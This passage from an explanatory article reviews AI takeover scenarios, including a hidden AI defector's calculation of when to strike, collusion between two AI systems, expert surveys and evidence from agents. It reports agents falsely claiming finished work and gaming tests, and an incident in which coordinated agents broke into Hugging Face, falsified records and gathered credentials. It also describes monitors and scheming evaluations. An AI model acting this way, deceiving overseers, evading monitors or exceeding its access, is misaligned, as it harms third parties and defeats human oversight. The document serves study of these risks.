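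Waiting also has to be worthwhile for the system. Let *p* be its chance of winning if it acts now, *q* its chance if it acts in a year, and *h* the chance that it loses its opportunity in the meantime. It does better to wait if:

(1 − *h*) × *q* > *p*

With some invented numbers for three stages of the story, this gives:

| Stage | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning in a year | Waiting pays if the yearly risk is below |
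|---|---|---|---|
| People can still pull the plug | 60% | 95% | 37% |
| AI runs the factories and weapons | 95% | 99% | 4% |
| The system has no rivals left | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Early on, a system gains so much by waiting that it should accept a lot of risk to keep its position. Later it gains little, so it will wait only if almost nothing can go wrong. Consensus-1 meets that condition quite well, since it has no rival and controls the government and media.

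In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 cares far more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years late would reduce the resources it could ever reach by only a tiny fraction, while it might lose everything in a failed coup. Mallen's argument about fitness-seekers implies that a system that wanted only a good score on today's task would have no such reason to wait.

The same reasoning explains why Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from OpenBrain's data centres. OpenBrain would probably notice an escape eventually, whereas a system that stays and seems loyal gets to design the next one. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit they could be wrong about this. Agent-4 might find it hard to give a successor the right goals, being caught might not have serious consequences for it, and escaped copies could act quickly without asking anyone.

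Delay exposes a hidden defector to three dangers in the story:

- **Discovery.** In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two people changing their minds would be enough. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, then questions isolated copies of older versions about their research. Their lies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.
- **Replacement.** A newer model with different goals would make Agent-4's patience pointless. Agent-4 therefore holds back on research that might replace it, and makes Agent-5 loyal to itself. It has 300,000 copies working on this at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers.
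- **Rivals.** The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, realises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Instead of exposing Agent-5, it makes a deal.

The two AI systems propose that a jointly designed successor, called Consensus-1, replace them in stages under international monitoring. Governments think Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves the two AI systems. Neither system has to trust the other, because if one broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight 30% of its own side's machines as well as all of its opponent's.

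Coordination is much easier in *AI 2027*, where two systems negotiate privately and merge, than in Christiano's 2019 account, where the breakdown requires many separate systems to defect at about the same time. But *AI 2027* assumes instead that almost all the power will end up with two systems.

### Whether one plan could hold together

The plan also assumes that hundreds of thousands of copies share the same goals, and that those goals survive the move to Agent-5 and then to Consensus-1. Today's models give some reason to doubt this. The Redwood Research author who watched Claude oversell its work thought the cause was more a jumble of habits than a single goal.

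*AI 2027* partly anticipates this objection. In the scenario, Agent-4 has a messy collection of conflicting drives and isn't sure which are its real goals. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself, as many human organisations do. It becomes more unified only when it redesigns itself as Agent-5. *AI 2027* says researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have, and calls its account a best guess made specific for the sake of the story.

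AI 2027 does not fully explain how Agent-4 could keep a secret and carry out a long plan before it has sorted out its own goals. Human organisations with mixed motives tend to leak, as OpenBrain does when someone gives the misalignment memo to a newspaper. Copies of one model are much more alike than employees are, which makes leaks less likely, but it also means that catching one copy lying is evidence against all of them.

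The outcome in AI 2027 depends heavily on whether people can read the AI systems' reasoning. In 2027, OpenBrain switches from models that reason in text to models that reason in long lists of numbers, which people can't follow. AI 2027 predicted that this switch would become worthwhile by April 2027. It says that if the AI systems that first automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches back to text, and its new model speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. OpenBrain can accept the slower pace because the government gives it most of its American rivals' computing power.

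### Rivals, chaos and incompetence

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published on its blog, changes two things. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only one month behind it, which seemed more realistic by early 2026, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. A reader of the forum copy (2026) noted that the scenario also assumes a competent US government. Close competition makes waiting much riskier for the AI. The system in the illustration above might accept a 37% risk of losing its opportunity within a year, but two rivals a month behind could easily raise that risk. It might then act early, while people can still fight back.

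*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a messier scenario. It is his median scenario for a catastrophe, not his median expectation for AI overall. He used to expect something like Christiano's 2019 account, with scheming appearing earlier.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI can replace a top researcher by 2027, and by 2030 billions of superhuman systems work throughout society, including in politics and the military. People never believe that these systems are loyal. The systems regularly try to switch off their safeguards and deceive their users, and some accidents kill people. Developers dismiss these problems and point out that the systems are very good at coding. No single failure is bad enough to outweigh the benefits, so companies keep using the systems.

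This gives a different answer to the question of why nobody steps in. In *AI 2027* a good record reassures people, while in Hobbhahn's scenario people get used to a bad one. Hobbhahn thinks developers will be able to control AI well enough for it to be a huge strategic advantage, but won't know how to control superintelligence. At least three companies are within six months of each other, and the move to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. During that time several dangers grow at once:

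- a war between countries that fear losing the race
- a deliberate attack by one country or group
- a company that becomes too strong for any government to control
- a country that becomes too strong for the others
- an AI system that takes control for itself

Hobbhahn compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. He can't say which danger would come first, and finds this unsatisfying because he wants to know what to work on. This uncertainty also makes the forecast hard to test. Having several routes to disaster makes some disaster more likely, but the disasters wouldn't be equally permanent. A group that used superintelligence to seize control could stop others from taking it back, while people might recover from a war or an attack unless the destruction was almost total.

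Ihor Kendiukhov thinks most of these stories overestimate humanity's competence. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), he argues that writers usually ask whether a brilliant artificial superintelligence (ASI) could beat a reasonably competent civilisation, and he cites *AI 2027* and Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* as examples. In such stories, he says, the AI tends to hide behind normal behaviour, use people to get around physical obstacles, and win because it can run so many copies of itself.

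Kendiukhov would like more stories in which AI is only slightly better than people and wins because they are careless. For example, a government might order a company to turn off its safety measures, or a company might skip a safety technique because it raises costs by 2%. Some people might openly help a misaligned system because they admire it or expect to profit. His real examples include a programming mistake at OpenAI that reversed a model's reward, so that training made the model as sexually explicit as possible. Nobody noticed until training had finished, because the team was asleep.

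If Kendiukhov is right, a system might not need to behave perfectly for years, because people would ignore the warnings anyway. But that also makes a sudden, permanent loss of control less likely. One reader replied that blundering systems would probably cause a series of smaller disasters, which might wreck chip factories and research labs before AI could kill everyone. Another hoped that a serious near miss would make organisations more careful. A third said that Kokotajlo doesn't consider the US government in *AI 2027* competent. That fits a story in which officials read the memo and vote to continue.

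### How the dates have held up

The title *AI 2027* made many people think its authors were confident about 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its detail. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A superhuman coder appears in the story in March 2027, but Lifland's own median for one was 2030.

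In July 2025 the authors moved their median 1.5 years later. In December they replaced a graph of AI progress because they had drawn the original curve incorrectly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

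The authors have also graded their own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% of that predicted, depending on the measures and how they combined them.

| Prediction for 2026 | The authors' verdict in August 2026 |
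|---|---|
| AI starts to automate coding early in the year | Very accurate |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | Basically right, though one index suggests four months |
| China merges its AI companies into a national project | Apparently hasn't happened |
| Leading companies can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | Probably not, because they aren't secure against current AI agents |
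| AI becomes a top concern for the public | The largest error, judging by the survey they chose |

The score for how much AI speeds up research was also low. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, a defender of the forecast said this was partly because AI had started further behind the forecast, even though it improved a lot afterwards. The defender cited a later study by the evaluation group METR, which showed that AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than the authors had assumed. A reply on Second Thoughts, a blog that had criticised the grading, added that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the forecast.

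Kokotajlo now also uses a simple calculation. He estimated in August that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

That gives about May 2028. Running the scenario at 75% of its original pace gives mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, thought their full model was too confident and lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All these forecasts assume that only technical limits slow AI down.

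If all the events in *AI 2027* unfolded at 75% of the scenario's pace from April 2025, people would lose their last chance of control in late 2028 instead of December 2027, and the takeover would come in early 2032. But so far the authors have mostly graded its predictions about how fast AI improves and spreads. A forecast can be right about coding and revenue and still be wrong about AI systems' goals. Earlier models in the story lie to get better ratings, but Agent-4 is the first to scheme against OpenBrain, in September 2027.

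The authors stressed in 2025 that neither ending was a recommendation and promised to publish their own proposals later. The AI Futures Project did so in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of. In August it proposed US rules for slowing down the most advanced AI. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

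## Where the scenarios disagree and how experts have rated them

The published scenarios differ in so many details that the important differences are hard to identify. In two 2021 papers, Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin sorted seven stories of AI takeover and examined what each assumes. They defined a takeover as a future in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions and have goals that are bad by human standards.

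### Seven scenarios and three variables

Clarke and Martin distinguished the scenarios by three variables: whether AI abilities improve suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. In their second paper, they added social conditions, such as how strongly competition pushes people to keep using AI, and considered how well quick fixes work.

Six of the stories come from Christiano and Critch or follow the older picture of a sudden takeover. In the seventh, an early scenario by Kokotajlo, AI spreads through the economy without a sudden jump until one system buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. *AI 2027* has a similar outline.

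| Scenario | Progress in AI | Who takes over | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Quick fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Sudden jump | One system | Outer or inner | Matters little | No time for them |
| Critch's flash economy | Sudden jump | Many | Outer | Strong | Might work, but there is no time to apply them |
| Christiano 2019, Part I | Gradual | Many | Outer | Quite strong | Partly work |
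| Christiano 2021 | Gradual | Many | Outer | Somewhat strong | Work, then fail |
| Critch's production web | Gradual | Many | Outer | Very strong | Work for a while, but people make less effort |
| Christiano 2019, Part II | Gradual | Many | Inner | Strong | Work poorly |
| Kokotajlo's early scenario | Gradual | One system | Outer or inner | A race for dominance | Not good enough in the time available |

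The second column describes how AI improves, not how people lose control. Three of the five scenarios in which AI improves gradually still end in a fairly sudden seizure of power: Christiano's 2021 story, his Part II and Kokotajlo's scenario.

Clarke and Martin also compared how far the systems' goals are from what people want. In Part I, the systems try to make the world look good on a wide range of measures. It would be hard to kill everyone and keep all of those measures looking good, so there may be an even chance that some people are left alone. The measures in the 2021 story are easier to fake, so the point of no return comes earlier. In Part II, the systems only have to stop people from taking back control, so they can act earlier still. If this is right, better measures could lengthen the erosion phase without preventing the sudden loss of control.

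Whether one system or many take over depends partly on how much advantage a lead gives. If AI progress becomes 100 times faster, a company that is one year ahead might have the equivalent of a century's head start. But if its rivals speed up just as much, staying a year ahead could be as hard as staying a century ahead is today. Clarke and Martin thought the effect would fall somewhere between these two.

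### What the slow stories assume about people

People have no time to respond in a fast scenario but years in a slow one, so a slow scenario's author has to explain why they respond badly. The author can assume less about what AI can do, though, because people have already given it factories, money and drones.

Competition is the usual explanation, and Clarke and Martin compared two precedents for it. Countries with nuclear weapons have refrained from using them in some wars where they might have helped, which suggests that people can resist a dangerous advantage. But people kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. AI would resemble nuclear weapons if a smaller disaster had already happened, if harm quickly followed a bad decision, and if everyone were sure that using the technology would be catastrophic. Climate change is the closer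 match for most of the slow scenarios, because the benefits come first and the danger is disputed.

The two papers disagree about how much competitive pressure Christiano's 2021 story needs. According to the first, it probably needs more than Part I, because people see more accidents and carry on anyway. According to the second, it needs less, because people put more effort into repairs. The stories evidently don't settle how strong competition has to be, even for close readers.

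Accidents can serve as warning shots, meaning small or medium-sized failures that reveal a larger danger. They may persuade governments to restrict AI, but they can also do lasting damage. Clarke and Martin devised a new scenario in which AI advisers mislead a government and autonomous weapons attack cities, leaving society too weak to resist a later takeover. There might be very few warnings, however. For example, a factory system and its automated auditor might both predict that people would eventually discover a fraud, and wait until the two systems were powerful enough to get away with it.

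Clarke and Martin called the effectiveness of quick fixes the "hackability" of alignment, and argued that the middle of the range is the most dangerous:

| How well fixes work | What people see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| They always work | Problems stop after each repair | AI gradually becomes safe |
| They hardly work at all | Accidents keep happening | People slow down or stop |
| They work until AI becomes very capable | Problems stop after each repair | People hand over more power, then face a failure they can't fix |

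People in the first and third rows see the same thing until it is too late, so they can't tell from a run of successful repairs which situation they are in. In the third row, a competent early response also postpones the failure until the systems are more powerful. Clarke and Martin thought there was a strong case that outer misalignment was heading for the failure in the third row, because developers train systems to produce results that people judge to be good. They were less sure about inner misalignment. They also thought that, with luck, the easiest way to build capable AI might turn out to be one that people can keep correcting.

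### How researchers rated the scenarios in 2020

Most early surveys asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, in a survey from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the likelihood at around 20%, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%.

In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause.

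| Scenario, as the survey described it | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence | 16% |
| AIs pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% together |
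| Something else | 25% |

The medians were also close together, at 10% to 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "something else", but the researchers did not all consider the scenarios about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

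The survey also doesn't measure how many researchers expected slow-then-sudden failure, because its third scenario excluded any case in which either of the first two also happened. A long erosion that ended in a revolt by influence-seeking systems would therefore count only under the second scenario, along with revolts without prior erosion.

The results are now mainly of historical interest because researchers answered before ChatGPT existed and before most of the slow-then-sudden stories had appeared. 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario since entering the field. Carlier and his colleagues pointed out that some may have done so simply because they had come to think another catastrophe would happen first.

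### What newer surveys add

The closest recent equivalent is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The risks included misalignment and loss of human agency. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines loss of human agency as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control.

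On average, the experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, and 9% if governments and companies took practical, affordable ones. Even with those precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, at least a 5% chance.

Either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so these figures are not probabilities of permanently losing control. Five years is also a short time for an erosion phase, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to imagine severe harm from a security failure than from gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the risks that most concerned the whole panel.

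Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If AI progress is rapid until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
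| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" here means AI remains a capable assistant, while "rapid" means it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. The columns therefore compare two levels of AI ability, not gradual and sudden losses of control. The question also leaves out futures in which people survive but hold no power.

The survey is more useful on warning shots. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Experts therefore thought a serious warning was far more likely than a global catastrophe. But the forecasters disagreed about whether such warnings would lead to protective rules in time. Clarke and Martin described much the same uncertainty in 2021.

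In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind such estimates. Of these, 51% agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off AI that behaved badly. Academics rated the second statement 2.93 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.29 among safety researchers. The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample included only about ten safety researchers and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

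Surveys often combine the two kinds of loss. At a February 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. One participant put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility. A critic complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views. Official definitions also combine the two kinds of loss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers both passive and active loss of control.

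*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they lose it permanently. A better survey could ask experts to estimate both, and then ask whether a permanent loss would involve a sudden break.

### How to read a detailed story as evidence

A vivid story can seem more believable than a vague one, but every detail the author adds makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that influence-seeking systems become common, a 40% chance that people then fail to correct them, and a 50% chance that many of them then defect together. The probability of all three is:

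0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%

Now suppose a story adds that a war triggers the break, that the break happens in 2031, and that it starts in a shipping company. If these details have probabilities of 25%, 10% and 10%, the chance of the whole story falls to 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700.

Showing that the war is unlikely does little to reduce the 6%, since a cyberattack or a flood might have the same effect. But if people turn out to be much better at correction, and the 40% falls to 4%, every version becomes a tenth as likely.

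The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point about Clarke and Martin's comparison. He said he meant his own report on power-seeking AI to cover nearly all their scenarios, whether they involved one system or many, and inner or outer misalignment, as long as the systems ended up seeking power and this caused a catastrophe.

Changing a detail in a scenario can show whether the ending depends on it. Critch varied which groups take which steps in the production web, and the ending stayed the same. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the ending can change if two committee members change their votes. Clarke and Martin considered a scenario less plausible if it required many separate decisions to go wrong.

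Having many scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several authors had read one another's work and their agreement partly reflects shared influences. The published scenarios may also miss the real danger. "Something else" had the highest median in the 2020 survey, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up.

### What remains in dispute

All the main slow-then-sudden accounts assume that correction fails to keep pace with AI. They give different reasons: in Christiano's 2021 story the fixes hide the problem, in Critch's stories competition punishes caution, and in *AI 2027* the committee has warnings but no proof. Shulman and Davidson doubt this assumption, because they expect people to use fairly trustworthy AI to improve the next systems. The accounts differ more on three other assumptions:

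| Account | Do AI systems have to seek influence? | Do failures have to be correlated? | How long is the slow phase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano 2019, Part II | Yes | Yes | Probably years |
| Christiano 2021 | Only to protect their scores | Yes | About three years |
| Critch's production web | No, competition is enough | Companies have to drift the same way | Years |
| Kasirzadeh | No | Yes, across different sectors | More than a decade |
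| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Economy, culture and state have to drift together | Long enough for AI to replace most human work |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Two systems have to cooperate | About three months |

Evidence that AI systems don't come to seek influence would seriously weaken Christiano's Part II and *AI 2027* but would barely affect Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. The evidence so far is limited. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the risk is low.

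Ngo doubts that many separate AI systems would defect together. This is a stronger objection to Christiano's Part II than to *AI 2027*, where only two systems have to cooperate.

The dispute about time is harder to interpret, because if the slow phase is short, people have less time to notice and fix problems but also less time to become dependent on AI.

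## Whether language-model agents game their measures or seek influence

The scenarios disagree about what AI systems would be trying to do, and researchers can now look for answers in language-model agents. This is difficult because the same bad act can have several causes. Suppose a travel company asks an agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for less than €100, and every hotel charges more. The agent breaks into a hotel's booking system and changes a price. There are at least three possible explanations:

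| Explanation | What the agent is after | Where it should misbehave most | What it should do after succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | Whatever the company's software counts as success, such as a receipt for less than €100 | Where checks are easy to fool | Lose interest |
| Over-persistence | A real booking | Where the task is very hard and it has no way to give up | Lose interest |
| Influence-seeking | Something that will outlast the booking | Where it can gain power without getting caught | Keep its access and hide it |

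The explanations overlap, and an agent of any of these kinds might collect passwords along the way. Good behaviour is weaker evidence against influence-seeking than against the other two, since an influence-seeking agent may be faking it.

### Cheating in everyday work

In his Redwood Research post about Claude overselling its work, Ryan Greenblatt gives many examples that look like proxy gaming. He once asked an agent to set up new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed error messages, but the agent told him the job was done. When he found that the computers didn't work and asked about them, the agent already knew that the script had failed.

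He asked another agent to change how a program ran so that users could interrupt it. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. All the existing tests passed because they still tested the old code.

Greenblatt tried making agents follow a checklist and print a statement that they had finished everything. They sometimes printed it without finishing, and they also blamed time limits that didn't exist. In another project, several agents worked on the same problem separately, and one cheated to get a much better score. The agent that combined their work knew about the cheating but didn't mention it until Greenblatt asked. On some kinds of very hard tasks, he saw Claude Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

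Many of these agents gave up too early, so over-persistence can't explain their behavior. They tended to skip work that was both hard to get right and hard to check. An agent loses nothing by leaving something out if the grader can't tell it's missing, and Greenblatt guesses that training taught the models to skip such work.

His evidence comes mainly from his own work, in which he often left agents running alone on tasks near the limit of their ability. He thinks people who supervise an agent closely on ordinary programming would see fewer problems. Some of the failures may also come from a lack of skill.

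METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows that the problem extends beyond one user. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. It also collected 24 incidents from public documents, leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes most of these incidents happened in real use. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of the 24, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more of them. The catalogue therefore can't show how common such incidents are, or which company's models behave worst.

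### The Hugging Face break-in

The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems. In each one, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

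*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined what the agents did next. It found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

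OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the wider timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents made the software store stop working; OpenAI later rebuilt it, which erased the messages |
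| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, but agents had by then gained control of one of its research clusters |

### What the agents wanted

Over-persistence clearly played a part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and many were probably impossible to solve in the intended way. These 198 problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Each of them was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as each of the other 700:

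(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that the agents driving the attack used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Some of them tried riskier methods the longer they worked on a problem.

But over-persistence doesn't explain why the agents tried so hard to fool the grader. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without solving the problems. They had also read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would inspect the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated.

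OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

An agent that was only trying to solve its problem would have no reason to create a false record of having solved it. The agents were trying to do what they believed the grader would reward. OpenAI's o3 broke a promise for a similar reason in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

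Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. Most agents had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Look around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
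| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the order of the list is strong evidence for proxy gaming. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials are more worrying. OpenAI noticed that some agents stopped thinking about their own problem and gathered whatever access might be useful to the group. This looks a lot like influence-seeking, although the access mostly served the group's attempts to cheat the test.

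Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, and others bypassed automated security checks. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small trials. The agents were trying to fool the grader. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people, but warned that their search could have missed better-hidden examples.

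The most useful evidence would be what the agents did with their access once they believed they had beaten the grader. A proxy-gaming agent should have submitted its answer and stopped using the access, whereas an influence-seeking one should have tried to keep it. But early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the group probably shut them down, so nobody knows what they would have done next.

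### How the agents worked together

These agents organised themselves within hours, although Ngo doubted that many AI systems would defect together. More than 50 were using the new message board by the end of its first few hours. One agent became a manager and, while active, sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. When another agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds switched to the attack, and over 90% of those active on the board at the time took part.

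The agents developed rules for working together. For example, one agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and first asked the others for consent. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. The rules didn't always work, and agents sometimes overwrote one another's files or ignored requests to wait.

Some agents also gave up their chances to help the group. Organisers recruited agents that were almost out of time to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results. One agent had plenty of time left but agreed to end its run, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many agents thought their scores were already lost, and an agent that cared only about its score might make such a sacrifice if it believed that. But others shared their discoveries when they had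 nothing to gain, and OpenAI thinks this habit of cooperating came from training agents to work in teams.

This is strong evidence that copies of one model can fail together. It is weaker evidence that systems from rival companies can fail together, which Christiano's 2019 account would probably also need. The agents' behavior resembles the cooperation between copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, but nobody has shown that these agents shared a long-term plan.

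Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One of these agents concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to harm a real company, then carried on when a different agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

A few agents refused to take part. Only three to six considered telling a human, and none did. If this is typical, people can't rely on AI systems to expose one another. However, these agents had no obvious way to report anything, and some thought reporting wasn't part of their task.

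The investigation has important weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could study and could remove private information from their report.

### Two other incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), officials said the agent was working on a health research task.

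EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the agent accessed the portal on 18 June and that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached individual patients' records. The agent may only have wanted better data for its research, which would be over-persistence. But an influence-seeking agent could have done the same thing, so outsiders can't tell which it was without seeing its reasoning.

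In September 2026 outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had used another outside system besides those in the Hugging Face test, posting on an abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI called this an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already shared.

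### Tests for hidden aims

OpenAI and Apollo Research have also tested models for scheming by giving them chances to pursue a goal secretly. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 all behaved in ways consistent with scheming. A new training method then reduced covert actions by a factor of up to 30.

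Covert actions are only a proxy for scheming. An agent that hides a mistake to protect its score acts covertly but may have no aim beyond that score. The Decoder adds that the models showed signs of detecting that they were being tested. The training may therefore have made them more honest or just better at recognising when to be honest.

Monitoring agents during ordinary work partly avoids this problem. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that monitors agents inside OpenAI. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because employees were deliberately testing the system. None set off the highest alert, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming.

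The monitor more often found agents that were too eager to get round restrictions for a user, which is consistent with over-persistence. The lack of top-level alerts is mildly reassuring, but a monitor can flag only behaviour that it recognises, and only where it is running. OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### How far instructions and training help

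After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into other systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. An agent with a strong, fixed desire for influence probably wouldn't change its behavior so easily, unless it was behaving well to avoid suspicion.

New training seems to help too. OpenAI used the incident to build another test, which gives a model a very hard or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted limits in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

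That is a large improvement, but a score of 0% doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model had a true failure rate of *p*, its chance of passing 100 independent trials would be:

(1 − *p*)^100

Agents with a 3% failure rate would still get through 100 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, so 100 clean trials couldn't confidently rule out a rate that high. If a company launched 10,000 such agents, about 300 would fail, and they might be able to find one another.

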